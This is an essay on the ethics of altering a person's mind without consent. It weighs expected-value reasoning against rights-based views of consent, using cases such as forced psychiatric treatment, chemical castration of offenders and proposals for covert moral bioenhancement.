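# Altering a person's mind without consent: expected benefit, rights and medical treatment under uncertainty

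## What consent does and what expected value measures

Doctors, courts and families sometimes act on a person's brain or mind without that person's agreement. Nurses inject antipsychotic drugs into patients who have refused them, and courts in some countries require sex offenders to take drugs that lower sexual desire. Such acts can do the person a great deal of good. Whether a good chance of a good result is enough to justify them depends on consent, which concerns who may decide, and on expected value, which is a way of ranking decisions whose outcomes are uncertain.

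*Surveying the Geneva impasse* (Martin and Gurbai, 2019), a study of a dispute among United Nations committees over forced care, describes two patients. One is a man who uses a wheelchair and is unconscious when a paramedic reaches him after an accident with a bus. He needs treatment at once, and he cannot consent to it but is not refusing it. The other is a woman with bipolar disorder who is entering an acute manic state. She, her family and her care team know that her manias can end in very severe harm to herself or others, even death, but she insists that she is not ill and refuses treatment.

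People disagree about the woman's case, but hardly anyone thinks the paramedic should stand back. Both the law and many bioethicists make an exception to the consent rule in emergencies when nobody knows what the patient wants.

### What makes consent valid

Informed consent is voluntary agreement by a person who has decision-making capacity and understands what a doctor or researcher proposes. Information, voluntariness and capacity are separate requirements, and failing any one can make the consent invalid.

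A doctor who lies about a prognosis, or states it in Latin that the patient cannot follow, has not obtained informed consent. How much a doctor must volunteer is less clear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes three standards that courts have used: what doctors conventionally tell patients, what a reasonable patient would want to know, and what this particular patient would want to know given her own values, reasonable or not. American, English and Welsh courts have largely moved away from the first standard.

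Even after disclosure, many people who join drug trials do not understand that they might receive a placebo. Some philosophers hold that their consent is still valid if the researcher explained things fairly, while others think participants must actually understand. The disagreement is especially awkward for treatments of the mind, because a person may be unable to understand beforehand what a change to her values or deepest preferences would do to her, however good the explanation.

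Agreement is voluntary when nobody has extracted it by threat or manipulation. Most philosophers define coercion as a threat to make someone seriously worse off than she is, or than she should be, unless she agrees. Medical ethics is stricter in practice, and even a threat of slight pain would void a patient's consent. Fear without a threat is harder to judge. Many ethicists doubt a patient's consent if she joins her own doctor's study because she worries that her care will suffer otherwise, even if the doctor never hinted that it would. A lack of good alternatives does not seem to make agreement involuntary on its own. Someone who must take a very unpleasant drug or die can still agree voluntarily.

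Clinicians use legal tests to assess decision-making capacity, which is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision. A person may therefore have the capacity to agree to a blood test but not to brain surgery. The woman entering mania understands the words her doctors use. She is more likely to have trouble weighing the decision, because the illness damages her judgment of risk.

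A refusal does not have to meet the same conditions as an agreement. Suppose an adult with capacity turns down a safe and urgent operation because of a simple factual mistake, and there is no time to correct it. His refusal is uninformed, but medical practice still forbids the surgeon to restrain him and operate.

### What consent changes

Consent matters morally because it changes what other people may do. Renzo (2022), in *Defective Normative Powers*, gives the example of a man who asks to borrow a friend's car. Taking it without her consent would wrong her, but when she says yes, she waives her right that he leave the car alone, and his duty to do so ends. The legal philosopher Heidi Hurd, in *Was the Frog Prince Sexually Molested?*, notes that consent turns a trespass into a dinner party and a battery into a football game. Similarly, a surgeon who operates without consent may be liable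 for battery.

Renzo notes that taking a friend's car with the friend's consent might still be wrong if the trip is unimportant and the friend's family badly needs the car. Consent removes the friend's own claim against the borrower, but it doesn't remove any other objection. Similarly, a patient who agrees to an operation has not excused the surgeon from operating with care.

Without a person's consent, their claim against an intervention remains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a rough statement of the usual rule in medical ethics, that a substantial intervention in the body of an adult with capacity is impermissible without her consent, at least when other people are not in severe danger. That holds even if the intervention would help her, her doctors recommend it, and she had agreed to it several times before changing her mind. A nurse drawing blood needs little more than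 an outstretched arm, but the need for explicit, well-informed consent grows with the risk, the effect on the person's life, and how far people disagree about the values involved. A treatment that may change how someone thinks and feels will usually rank high on all three.

### Nonconsensual and involuntary interventions

An intervention is nonconsensual if it is done without the person's valid consent, whether or not the person could have given or refused it. A nonconsensual intervention is also involuntary if the person refuses or resists it. The paramedic's treatment of the unconscious man is therefore nonconsensual but not involuntary, while a psychiatrist's injection of the woman over her objections is both.

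Ordinary usage is much looser. Smart, Kalathil and colleagues (2025), in *"Involuntary" and "Voluntary" in Psychiatric, Behavioral, and Mental Health Services*, collected 162 publications in which American clinicians defined these words. Of the sources that defined "involuntary", 23% described a patient who actively opposed the intervention, 11% described one who merely had not agreed, and more than half did not specify which. Some psychiatric hospitals admit people only through civil commitment, a legal order, so even a suicidal person who asks for a bed may be admitted as an involuntary patient.

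Martin and Gurbai avoid the word for this reason and speak instead of coercive treatment, meaning treatment contrary to the patient's reasonably ascertainable will or preference. By that definition, treating even a silent patient could be coercive, for instance if he carried a card refusing the treatment.

Confusing the two categories affects policy. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities has told states to require the free and informed consent of disabled people before any treatment, and to let nobody else consent for them. As Martin and Gurbai point out, a paramedic who took this literally could not give the unconscious man first aid. A ban on treating people who object would still allow her to treat him.

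Treatment can be nonconsensual even when no one uses force. Pugh and Douglas (2016), in *Justifications for Non-Consensual Medical Intervention*, distinguish compulsion, which makes refusal impossible, from coercion, which leaves refusal possible but makes the consequences of refusing worse. A prisoner who takes a drug because his parole depends on it has agreed to take it, but the treatment is still nonconsensual if the pressure was enough to invalidate his agreement.

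People also intervene for different reasons. Paternalism is interference with a person for that person's own good. Philosophers call it soft when something impairs the person's choice and hard when nothing does. Quarantine is meant to protect other people, so its defenders do not have to show that the quarantined person gains anything.

Neurointerventions, which change the brain directly by physical, chemical or biological means, can serve either purpose. Dore‐Horgan (2022), in *'If we don't have consent, we need to have beneficence'*, takes her examples from criminal justice. British courts can require offenders who misuse drugs to accept an opioid substitute, and some American and European jurisdictions make libido-suppressing drugs part of a sex offender's sentence or a condition of release. The main aim is to prevent crime, but an offender who overcomes an addiction also benefits, and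 a doctor might offer the same substitute to a man who poses no great danger to anyone, purely for his sake. Dore‐Horgan argues that when the state treats offenders without consent, it should use only treatments that it can expect to benefit them, as a safeguard against abuse. Treating the woman entering mania could serve both purposes, because she may hurt herself or someone else.

### Expected value

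Treatments of the mind have uncertain results, and a doctor who says that one is "likely to help" has given only part of the information needed to judge it. Expected value is a way to put a single number on an uncertain prospect. Multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, then add up the products:

EV = (p₁ × v₁) + (p₂ × v₂) + … + (pₙ × vₙ)

Suppose that a patient's life will score 40 if nobody treats her, on a scale where the number stands for how well her life goes and higher is better. A brain treatment would give her an 80% chance of 90 and a 20% chance of 10. Its expected value is

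(0.8 × 90) + (0.2 × 10) = 72 + 2 = 74,

which is 34 points better than leaving her alone. She will not end up at 74, however. If a hundred people in her position had the treatment, about eighty of them would reach 90 and about twenty would fall to 10, thirty points below where they would have been without it. The average would be 74. Whoever decides for one patient does not know which group she will join.

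A treatment can be likely to benefit a patient and still have a lower expected value than no treatment. Suppose a treatment has a 70% chance of an outcome worth 50 and a 30% chance of an outcome worth 0, while doing nothing is worth 40. Most patients would gain from the treatment, but its expected value is only (0.7 × 50) + (0.3 × 0) = 35, because a 70% chance of gaining 10 doesn't make up for a 30% chance of losing 40. Conversely, if the brain treatment succeeded only 40% of the time, it would probably harm the patient, but its expected value would be 42. At a success rate of 37.5%, its expected value would equal that of no treatment.

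The formula doesn't specify what its numbers measure. Decision theorists usually speak of expected utility, where an outcome's utility reflects how strong the reasons are for choosing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* uses "expected value" only when utility matches some independent measure of how good the outcome is. A person who dreads bad outcomes can give them utilities far below their scores on such a measure, and the same calculation will then favor caution. But with the other numbers unchanged, she would turn down the brain treatment only if she gave its bad outcome a utility below −160 instead of 10.

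Some people reject the averaging altogether. Under the rule called maximin, one chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad, which here means leaving the patient untreated, since 40 is better than 10. Mason (2013), in *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness*, suggests that maximin may sometimes be the more appropriate rule, for example when the risks fall disproportionately on one person or group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) counts imprecise probabilities and goods that cannot be compared on one scale among the main challenges to expected utility. Both seem likely to come up in psychiatry. A doctor may not know whether the chance of success is 80% or 60%, and treatment may replace a patient's distress with an emotional flatness that she finds hard to compare with it.

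### The doctor and the three drugs

Under uncertainty, the right choice can be one that is certain not to produce the best outcome. The philosopher Frank Jackson's *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection* (1991) gives the example of a physician, Jill, who has three drugs to choose from for her patient John's fairly minor skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve the complaint but will not cure it. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill John, and Jill cannot tell which is which.

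It seems clear that Jill should prescribe A, even though she knows it is not the best drug for John. One of B and C would cure him completely and the other would kill him, but she doesn't know which is which. If she chose the drug most likely to be best, she would have to pick B or C, since each has an even chance of being best and A has none. Expected value gives the sensible answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on uncertainty values a complete cure at 100, a partial cure at 90 and John's death at −100. By prescribing A, Jill gives up ten points compared with a complete cure, but she avoids an even chance of killing him. The expected value of A is 90, while that of B or C is (0.5 × 100) + (0.5 × −100) = 0.

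Mason reports that Fred Feldman rejects this verdict. He discusses a case with the same structure as the example, a version of which she notes Donald Regan had published in 1980, and still insists that the right act is the one that would in fact turn out best. Mason thinks the example alone does not refute him, but she argues on other grounds that rightness depends on what a reasonable person would believe and value in the circumstances. Many philosophers allow more than one sense of "ought". If B proves to be the cure, Jill can say afterward that B would have been the right drug, and nobody should blame her for having prescribed A. If she had prescribed B and happened to cure John, she would deserve blame for gambling with his life. By the same reasoning, a doctor whose patient ends up at 10 after the brain treatment has not necessarily judged badly.

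### Five positions

Jackson's story doesn't depend on what John thinks of the drugs. Expected value ranks the options for whoever is choosing, and consent bears on who gets to choose, so anyone deciding when involuntary treatment is justified has to explain how the two are related. Five prominent positions differ over a patient who refuses a treatment that would take her from 40 to an expected 74.

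Some hold that doctors may treat a patient without her consent if doing so has a higher expected value than any alternative, after counting the harms of overriding her. Defenders of rights regard her consent as a constraint that better consequences alone do not override. Others hold that her refusal is binding if she is able to make this decision, and that someone else may make it for her if she is not. Those who rely on hypothetical consent ask what she would agree to in specified conditions, such as being well and fully informed. Some would accept consent that she gave in advance, while she was well, or that she gives afterward, when she has lived with the result.

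## The view that expected benefit decides

Consequentialists hold that the right act is the one with the best consequences or, when the consequences are uncertain, the one with the highest expected value. Utilitarians are consequentialists who count only well-being and count everyone's equally. They think a doctor may treat a patient who refuses if treating her has a higher total expected value, for her and everyone else, than anything else he could do. Her refusal still matters to them, but only because it is evidence about what is good for her and because overriding it has bad effects.

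Savulescu and Wilkinson (2019), in *Consequentialism and the Law in Medicine*, recommend starting with this view. Anyone who rejects the option with the best consequences accepts that somebody will suffer, or live a worse life than she could have, for the sake of a rule or principle, and they think that is often hard to justify. The life of the patient described earlier scores 40 without treatment and an expected 74 with the brain treatment. Anyone who would leave her untreated should be able to explain what she or anyone else gains in return for the 34 expected points she loses.

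Consequentialists deny that a doctor who leaves her alone has done nothing to her. The philosopher James Rachels compared two men who each stand to inherit money if a young cousin dies. Smith drowns the boy in his bath. Jones goes in meaning to do the same, finds that the boy has slipped and hit his head, and watches him drown. Rachels thinks the two men are equally to blame. The cautious doctor has none of Jones's motives, but consequentialists hold him responsible for harm he could have foreseen and prevented, just as they would if he had treated her and it had gone badly.

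### Why a utilitarian usually asks for consent

Utilitarians nevertheless want doctors to ask for consent nearly all the time. A patient usually knows her own circumstances better than her doctor does, and she cares more about how her life goes. Medical training does not teach a doctor how much this patient would mind being drowsy at work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that consent protects patients from careless doctors and from confident doctors who turn out to be wrong.

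Overriding people also damages trust. Patients who expect doctors to ignore their refusals may stop taking medical advice or decline to join research. A doctor could examine a man's testicles without his consent and do him no physical harm, but if people found out, they would trust doctors less.

These reasons do not cover every case. Savulescu and Wilkinson mention patients who refuse a blood transfusion because they are afraid of needles, or antibiotics because they believe prayer will heal them. If the patient has capacity, the law requires doctors to respect the refusal, even if the patient will die. But the argument that a patient knows her own interests best has little force when the doctor has good reason to think the patient is mistaken about them.

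The utilitarian John Stuart Mill held that pleasure and freedom from pain are the only things desirable as ends, yet he also wrote in *On Liberty* that "Over himself, over his own body and mind, the individual is sovereign". Savulescu and Wilkinson reconcile the two claims by pointing out that Mill counted individuality as part of well-being. On this view, someone who lets others choose his plan of life may end up on a good path, but his life will lack something important because it is not his own. Society may therefore interfere with him to prevent harm to other people, but not merely for his own good. Savulescu and Wilkinson call this view liberal welfarist consequentialism and give it two values, liberty and well-being.

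On Mill's view, the patient's choice is part of the outcome. If forcing treatment on her makes her life worse in itself, then 74 is too high, because it leaves out that loss. It is hard to say how large the loss is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a severe or permanent illness will usually reduce a person's well-being more than a small loss of autonomy would, and that no standard theory of well-being implies that a patient's life always goes better when she gets her own way. A utilitarian can count overriding her as a serious loss, but he has to accept that loss when the expected benefit is large enough.

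### Refusal as evidence

The brain treatment leaves the patient at 90 if it succeeds and at 10 if it fails. If p is the chance of success, its expected value is

90p + 10(1 − p) = 10 + 80p.

The expected value of treating her equals 40, the value of leaving her alone, when the chance of success is 37.5%. She gains 50 points if treatment succeeds and loses 30 if it fails, so three successes make up for five failures. Medical decision analysts call this kind of calculation the threshold approach.

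An 80% chance of success is far above the threshold. But 80% is the figure for patients in general, and this patient has refused. Suppose that 20% of the people whom the treatment would help refuse it, and 90% of the people whom it would harm refuse it. The second group might, for example, have a history of reacting badly to similar drugs, or simply know themselves well. Of a hundred patients, the treatment would help eighty, of whom sixteen refuse, and harm twenty, of whom eighteen refuse. So thirty-four people refuse, and the treatment would help only sixteen of them:

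16 ÷ 34 ≈ 47%.

For a patient who refuses, the expected value is about (0.47 × 90) + (0.53 × 10), or 48. Her refusal reduces the expected gain from 34 points to about 8.

If the doctor overrides her refusal, she may be frightened and humiliated, nurses may have to hold her down, and she may avoid doctors for years afterward. Other patients may hear about it. A utilitarian will say that the doctor should respect her refusal if the harm from all this comes to more than about 8 points, and treat her if it comes to less.

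The result depends heavily on who refuses. If only 10% of the people whom the treatment would help refused it, a refusal would lower the chance of success to about 31% and the expected value to about 35. The doctor would then have reason to leave her alone even if overriding her did no harm in itself. If refusal were equally common among people the treatment would help and people it would not, it would be no evidence about the treatment's chance of success, and the expected value would stay at 74. The woman entering mania, who insists that she is not ill, may be close to that case, since her illness would probably lead her to refuse helpful and unhelpful treatments about equally. A man who refuses an injection because he is afraid of needles has also given his doctor no reason to doubt the drug, although the doctor should count his fear against giving it.

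A doctor who does this calculation is also judging his own reliability, in a case where the patient disagrees with him. Suppose he believes the treatment works for 80% of patients when it actually works for 60%, and the refusal rates are the same as before. Out of a hundred patients, the treatment would help sixty, of whom twelve refuse, and harm forty, of whom thirty-six refuse. Only a quarter of those who refuse would benefit. Treating them would have an expected value of 30, which is 10 points worse than not treating them, though the doctor would expect a gain of 8 points each. Later evidence on how well doctors can predict the benefits of involuntary treatment therefore matters a lot to this view.

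### Rules of thumb and single cases

In 2017 a British court convicted a transplant surgeon of assault for using a laser to write his initials on two patients' livers. Savulescu and Wilkinson say there was clear evidence that the marks had no medical effect. An act consequentialist, who judges each act by its own consequences, may find little wrong with what he did as long as nobody hears of it. A rule consequentialist judges acts by the rules that would have the best consequences if people followed them. A rule that let surgeons make personal marks on unconscious patients would lead to harm in other cases and reduce trust in surgeons.

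The hundred patients show how following a rule can do better than making exceptions that each seem sensible. If a clinic treats all of them, their average score is 74. If it treats only the sixty-six who agree, it helps sixty-four, harms two, and leaves thirty-four at 40, for an average of 71.4. Respecting every refusal therefore lowers the total score by 260 points. But suppose people learn that the clinic treats patients who have refused. Each of the sixty-six willing patients had an expected gain of about 48 points from treatment. If six of them stay away, they lose about 285 points between them, which is more than the 260 gained by overriding refusals, so the clinic would have done better to respect every refusal.

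A careful act consequentialist would count those six as well, if he had the time and could predict them. The utilitarian philosopher Richard Hare proposed two levels of moral thinking to deal with such limits. In everyday life, he argued, people should follow simple rules, such as not killing and being honest, because they rarely have time to calculate. When the rules conflict, or a case is very unusual, they should think more critically and choose the act with the best consequences. Respecting a refusal fits well among the everyday rules, because a doctor who recalculates whenever a patient says no will often overrate his own judgment and forget about the patients who are not in the room.

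### Whose attitude to risk should count

So far the calculation has treated a gamble as equal to a sure thing with the same average value. Many people disagree. A risk-averse person prefers, of two options with the same average value, the one with less spread in its possible outcomes. Studies have found that doctors' own attitudes to risk affect what they choose for their patients. Makins (2023), in *Patients, doctors and risk attitudes*, argues that the patient's attitude should count instead.

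Makins starts from the principle, which few people dispute, that doctors should defer to patients about how good or bad the possible outcomes would be. One reason is respect for the patient's autonomy. The other, which matters more to a utilitarian, is that her preferences either determine what is good for her or are good evidence of it. Patients also have preferences about risk, and he sees no reason to treat these differently. If a patient prefers the safer option, that is at least evidence that the safer option is better for her.

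This can change the result in the running example. The philosopher Lara Buchak proposed a version of expected utility in which a cautious person gives less weight to the chance of the better outcome. A standard way to model caution is to square that chance, which makes the brain treatment worth 10 + 80p² instead of 10 + 80p. With an 80% chance of success, it is worth about 61 to a cautious patient, still well above 40. With a 47% chance, it is worth about 28, so the doctor should leave her alone if she has refused, even before considering her distress. The treatment would be worth the risk to her only if its chance of success were at least about 61%.

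Buchak herself thinks that a person's attitude to risk is a way of pursuing their desires, not one of those desires. If so, it is not obvious why doctors should defer to it, since nobody expects a doctor to agonize over a choice just because the patient would. Makins also describes a patient who always plays it safe but wishes she did not, because she keeps missing out on benefits. He responds to both problems by arguing that doctors should defer to the attitude the patient endorses on reflection, which may differ from the one she shows. Identifying that attitude would take some care, especially if the patient is distressed or her illness affects her judgment.

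A utilitarian who cares only about totals might ignore all this. Of the thirty-four people who refuse, sixteen would gain 50 points each and eighteen would lose 30 each, for a net gain of 260. John Rawls objected that such reasoning overlooks the separateness of persons. Here, the eighteen who lose get nothing from the others' gains. Utilitarians can weaken the objection by counting each person's aversion to risk as part of her good, as Makins's argument allows, but they still add up gains and losses across different people.

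### A secret success

Suppose a patient has refused the brain treatment, and her doctor gives it to her anyway while she is under anesthetic for another operation. The treatment works, and she lives to 90. Nobody ever finds out, so she is never distressed about it. None of the bad effects that usually make a utilitarian insist on consent has occurred, yet most people would say the doctor wronged her.

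A utilitarian can reply that the doctor acted wrongly given what he knew. His gamble had an expected gain of about 8 points, and he could not be sure that it would stay secret. Even a 1% chance of a scandal that kept seventeen willing patients away, at a loss of about 48 points each, would make the expected loss larger than the expected gain. He was like Jill would have been if she had prescribed one of the two drugs that might have killed John and happened to pick the cure.

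The objector can change the example so that the doctor was certain of both success and secrecy. Hare's followers can answer that real doctors are never in this position, and that a doctor who looked for such opportunities would usually be wrong about them. On their view, we should therefore train doctors to find secret treatment unthinkable and blame those who give it. People's sense that the secret treatment in the example is wrong would then come from a good moral education, which is a poor guide to a case so unlike any they will meet.

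This explains the intuition, but it also means that the act was right if the doctor really was certain, which critics find hard to accept. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it seems inappropriate for the need for consent to depend on how easily a laboratory could trace the drug. The doctor also seems to have wronged this patient, not only the future patients who might have lost their trust in doctors. The bioethicist Nir Eyal has raised this kind of objection to defenses of consent that rely on trust. Torbjörn Tännsjö, who thinks that only pleasure and pain ultimately matter, replied in *Utilitarianism and informed consent* (2014) that his view supports consent in roughly the form it takes in Western medicine and does not conflict with common sense.

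Other utilitarians can say more than Tännsjö about what the patient lost. If well-being consists in getting what one wants, her life went worse in one respect, even if she never finds out, because she wanted the doctor not to treat her and he did. Mill could add that part of her life is no longer of her own making. However, Mill and those who hold the desire view would have to weigh these losses against a guaranteed gain of 50 points. If the loss is smaller than the gain, they too must say that the doctor did the right thing, and they cannot say that he wronged her.

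### Compulsory and covert moral enhancement

Some philosophers have defended secretly treating whole populations to prevent a catastrophe. Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, argue that it is much easier to do great harm than great good. Most drivers could kill several people today by steering into a crowd, but very few will get the chance to save as many. As technology improves, more people will be able to use biological or other weapons to cause what they call Ultimate Harm, which would make worthwhile life on Earth impossible forever. Persson and Savulescu doubt that moral education will be enough to prevent this, and they want scientists to look for biological ways to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice, though no safe and effective method of such "moral bioenhancement" exists.

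They once held that such a treatment, if anyone developed it, should be compulsory, because the people most likely to cause a catastrophe are the least likely to volunteer. Their later work moved away from this, as Richard Gibson notes in *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement* (2020). Parker Crutchfield goes further than their original position. In *Compulsory Moral Bioenhancement Should Be Covert* (2019), he argues that if moral bioenhancement ought to be compulsory, whoever runs the program ought to keep it secret. Doctors could give it to children along with their vaccines, without telling the children or their parents, and perhaps without knowing about it themselves. It could also be added to the public water supply.

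Crutchfield assumes that the treatment would be safe and effective, and that nothing else would prevent the catastrophe. He then compares an open program with a secret one. Some people would avoid an open program, which would make the catastrophe more likely, and others would suffer from knowing that the state had altered their minds against their will. The state would have to fine, isolate or imprison people who refused, and the rich could pay the fines. A secret program would avoid these problems, so he thinks it does better on utility, liberty, equality and fairness. He grants that an open program is more transparent, probably better for trust and possibly better for solidarity. He also grants that the discovery of a secret program could destabilize society.

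Crutchfield also argues that a secret program would be better for autonomy, because people who knew where their new desires came from would find it hard to accept them as their own. This is unconvincing. Deceiving a person about the origin of her desires makes her more comfortable with them but gives her no more control over them. Consent given afterward also raises the question of how far a person's approval of her altered values can justify the change.

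Even on utilitarian terms, the argument for a secret program depends on numbers that nobody has. Austin-Eames (2023), in *Should Moral Bioenhancement Be Covert?*, accepts that an open program would leave a greater risk of catastrophe, but points out that Crutchfield does not know how much greater. He compares the secret program with a plan to disguise Covid-19 vaccines as flu vaccines. Only 3% of people in the UK were refusing the vaccine in the summer of 2021, so the plan would have gained little while risking a disastrous loss of trust. A larger secret program would need many people to cooperate, and they seem unlikely to all keep quiet. Austin-Eames adds that people might be happy to know about an open program, for instance because they expected it to reduce crime, and that only an open program would allow them to dissent.

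Crutchfield's main answer is that the harm of the catastrophe is indefinitely great, so dishonesty is like a white lie by comparison. But he also says that a 50% chance of catastrophe seems enough to justify starting the program and that a one in a thousand chance seems too small. If the harm were indefinitely great, a one in a thousand chance would be enough, and so would a far smaller one. His judgment about the small chance is more sensible than his claim about indefinite harm, and it means that he has to estimate the harms of secrecy and weigh them like any others.

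A milder use of the same reasoning is the God Machine, an imaginary computer that reads everyone's mind and intervenes only when someone is about to commit an act like murder, torture or rape. It then changes the person's mind without his noticing. In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, Persson and Savulescu (2016) accept that this interference is bad in itself, which is why the machine ignores petty theft, but they think that preventing such terrible acts outweighs it. The bioethicist John Harris calls the machine horrific and objects that people would no longer learn from their moral mistakes. Persson and Savulescu answer that people could still learn from the smaller ones. The machine is much easier to defend than the secret drug, because it is designed to act only on people who are about to do something terrible. Mill would also allow society to restrain such people, but he would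 be unlikely to accept this method.

In *Moral Enhancement and the Public Good*, Crutchfield (2021) drops the condition and argues that everyone should receive moral bioenhancement without knowing it. A utilitarian can accept his principle and still reject the program, because people who refuse a treatment sometimes know something its designers do not, as did the eighteen patients whom the brain treatment would have harmed. Nobody can refuse a secret drug, and if it harmed some of the people taking it, neither they nor their doctors would know to suspect it.

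## The view that consent is a right which benefit cannot replace

A utilitarian struggles to explain how a doctor could wrong a patient by secretly giving her a treatment that she had refused and that made her life better, but defenders of rights can explain it easily. The patient had a right not to be treated by the doctor, which only she could waive, and she had not waived it. They would say the same if he treated her openly. On their view, an expected gain from 40 to 74 is a good reason to offer the treatment, but it does not permit him to give it without her consent.

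### A claim and the power to waive it

The American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld (1879–1918) broke rights down into simpler parts. Philosophers still use his terms, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* sets out. One person has a claim on another when the other has a duty to her. A patient has a claim that her doctor not inject her, so he has a duty to her not to do it. She also has a power, the ability to change someone's claims or duties, which she uses when she waives her claim by consenting. She has an immunity as well, because other people cannot waive her claim for her.

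A doctor can inject the same drug whether or not the patient agrees, and it may help her just as much. But on this view he cannot waive her right not to be injected, just as a careful driver cannot give himself permission to borrow a friend's car. He owes her a duty not to inject her without her consent, so he wrongs her if he breaks it.

Respecting this right is different from wanting people to run their own lives well. DeGrazia and Millum point out in *Autonomy* that autonomy, or self-rule, is usually good for people, as utilitarians agree, and that it also gives them rights. People keep these rights, including the right to decide what others may do to their bodies, even when they choose badly. The philosopher Joel Feinberg thought that self-rule would mean little without a "right to err, to be mistaken, to decide foolishly".

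### Nozick's side constraints

The philosopher Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that rights are side constraints, which limit what a person may do in pursuit of any goal, however good. Suppose a bystander can stop a murderer from killing three people only by killing a fourth person who threatens nobody. Nozick held that the bystander must not do it, although three deaths are worse than one. Portmore (2021), in *Consequentializing Constraints*, gives a general definition, on which a moral view contains a constraint against a kind of act if it forbids a person to do it even to prevent two or more others from each doing something morally comparable.

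Suppose three psychiatrists are each about to inject a patient who has refused. A fourth could stop them by injecting one of her own patients against his will, because the scandal would force the hospital to end the practice. She should do so if the only aim is to minimize the number of forced injections, but a constraint against them forbids it. Her own patient has a claim that she not inject him, and she may not use him to protect other patients' claims on their doctors.

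This can look paradoxical, since she would be refusing to do something once even if doing it would make it happen less often. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* traces the paradox to the assumption that an act is wrong because its results are bad, and that we can add up bad results across people. Nozick rejected that assumption, as Rawls had, because persons are separate. Someone may sensibly put up with pain now to avoid worse pain later, but only because she gets the benefit herself. Nozick concluded that sacrificing one person for others means ignoring that this person has only one life and that it is their own.

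That argument is harder to apply to medicine, because when a doctor treats a patient for her own good, the same person bears the burden and gets the benefit. Nozick admitted that an argument against sacrificing one person for another does not rule out paternalism.

Nozick's discussion of compensation makes the problem worse. He allows people to cross someone's boundaries without her consent if they compensate her fully for any loss. Lawyers call this protecting a claim with a liability rule, whereas a property rule requires the owner's agreement. If a liability rule governed a patient's brain, a doctor could treat her without asking. He would owe her nothing if she went from 40 to 90, and the equivalent of 30 points if she fell to 10, supposing that anything could make up for such a loss. Defenders of rights need a property rule to say that he wronged her in both cases. Nozick returns to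 one later in his book, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he never gives a compelling argument that people have a right against interference that leaves them better off.

### Respect for persons and the anesthetized patient

Defenders of consent have looked for that argument in several places. Many bioethicists turn to Immanuel Kant, who held that we must treat people as ends and never merely as means. The philosopher Alan Donagan took this to imply that nobody may interfere when a person pursues happiness in whatever way seems best to her. Consent would then matter as a form of respect, whether or not it benefited her.

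Kant's support for this view is doubtful. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, he asked whether a person could possibly or rationally agree to the way others treat her, not whether she had agreed. A doctor might therefore argue that he respects a patient by treating her without her consent, because a rational patient would choose an expected 74 over 40.

A more basic difficulty comes from patients who are unconscious. Suppose a surgeon repairing a woman's hernia tries out an experimental procedure on her while she is under anesthetic. The procedure is harmless and leaves no trace. Nobody had mentioned it to her, so she had not refused it, and it did not interrupt anything she was doing or upset any of her plans. The surgeon has still grossly violated the requirement of consent. But if respecting autonomy means leaving people free to act on their own choices, it is hard to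 say how he failed to respect hers.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point by comparing two doctors who check a man for cancer. One examines his testicles without his consent, and the other looks closely at a mole on his cheek from across the desk. They interfere equally little with the man's plans, but the first has done something seriously wrong and the second may have done nothing wrong. The main difference seems to be that the first doctor touched a private part of the man's body.

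A Kantian could reply that autonomy includes the final say over one's own body, awake or asleep. This reply gives the right answer about the surgeon, but it assumes that a person has the final say over her body and not over who looks at her face, which is what we wanted to explain.

Forced treatment can also increase a person's autonomy. The philosopher David Velleman argued that the option of euthanasia can be a burden, because a dying patient's family may press her to take it. A doctor who forcibly gave her an antidote might therefore leave her, and other patients like her, freer. Epright (2010) argues in *Coercing Future Freedom* that doctors may sometimes coerce patients with psychotic disorders into treatment, because the illness could otherwise damage their future ability to make decisions.

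Defenders of rights answer that we must respect people's choices, which is different from giving them as much autonomy as possible. Similarly, Nozick's bystander may not kill one person to save three. The defenders' answer is consistent, but it means that the value of autonomy cannot be the whole reason for the right. If it were, we should want people to have more autonomy, and a doctor could sometimes give a patient more by forcing treatment on them.

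### Self-ownership, domination and dignity

John Locke wrote that "every Man has a Property in his own Person". If a patient owns her body, we can easily explain why the surgeon wronged her while she slept, since an owner may object to a harmless trespass even if she was away at the time and it is petty of her to mind. But saying that she owns her body may just be another way of saying that she decides what happens to it. Ownership also fails to explain why touching someone's genitals is so much worse than touching his cheek, or why a doctor must describe the risks before he operates, since people who ask to use someone's property seldom have to explain so much.

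Other philosophers start from freedom from domination, the idea that nobody should live under another person's arbitrary control. Patients depend heavily on doctors, who usually know much more than they do, and requiring consent limits what doctors can do with that advantage. The idea also explains why volunteers in medical research may leave at any time, whatever they agreed to at the start. However, other safeguards can prevent arbitrary control too. A judge and an independent psychiatrist might both review the decision to inject the woman entering mania, and a tribunal might hear her appeal. No doctor would then have arbitrary power over her, but she would still be receiving an injection she had refused.

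Warren Quinn argued more directly that a person's body and mind are parts of him, so he should have the main say over what others do to them, and that denying him that say would be "a grave indignity". This argument covers the unconscious patient without treating her body as a possession. It also covers the mind, though some philosophers think the mind needs a separate right.

Quinn has little to add when critics ask why it is fitting for people to have this say. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Jeremy Bentham's complaint that the doctrine of natural rights was "so much flat assertion", and notes that Thomas Nagel, who defends a view of this kind, admits that the value behind it is hard to explain. This problem is less damaging than it sounds, because most people are more certain that the surgeon wronged his patient than they are of any theory about why, and because utilitarians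 also eventually run out of reasons when asked why well-being matters.

### Infringing a right and violating it

Few defenders of rights think that rights hold no matter what. Nozick left open whether people may break a side constraint to avoid a "catastrophic moral horror". Nagel accepts that some evils are bad enough to justify murdering or torturing an innocent person to prevent them. A philosopher who concedes this has to say how much good is enough to override a right. *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) argues that Nozick slides from "to some extent" to "entirely". His arguments may show that rights carry great weight, but not that nothing outweighs them.

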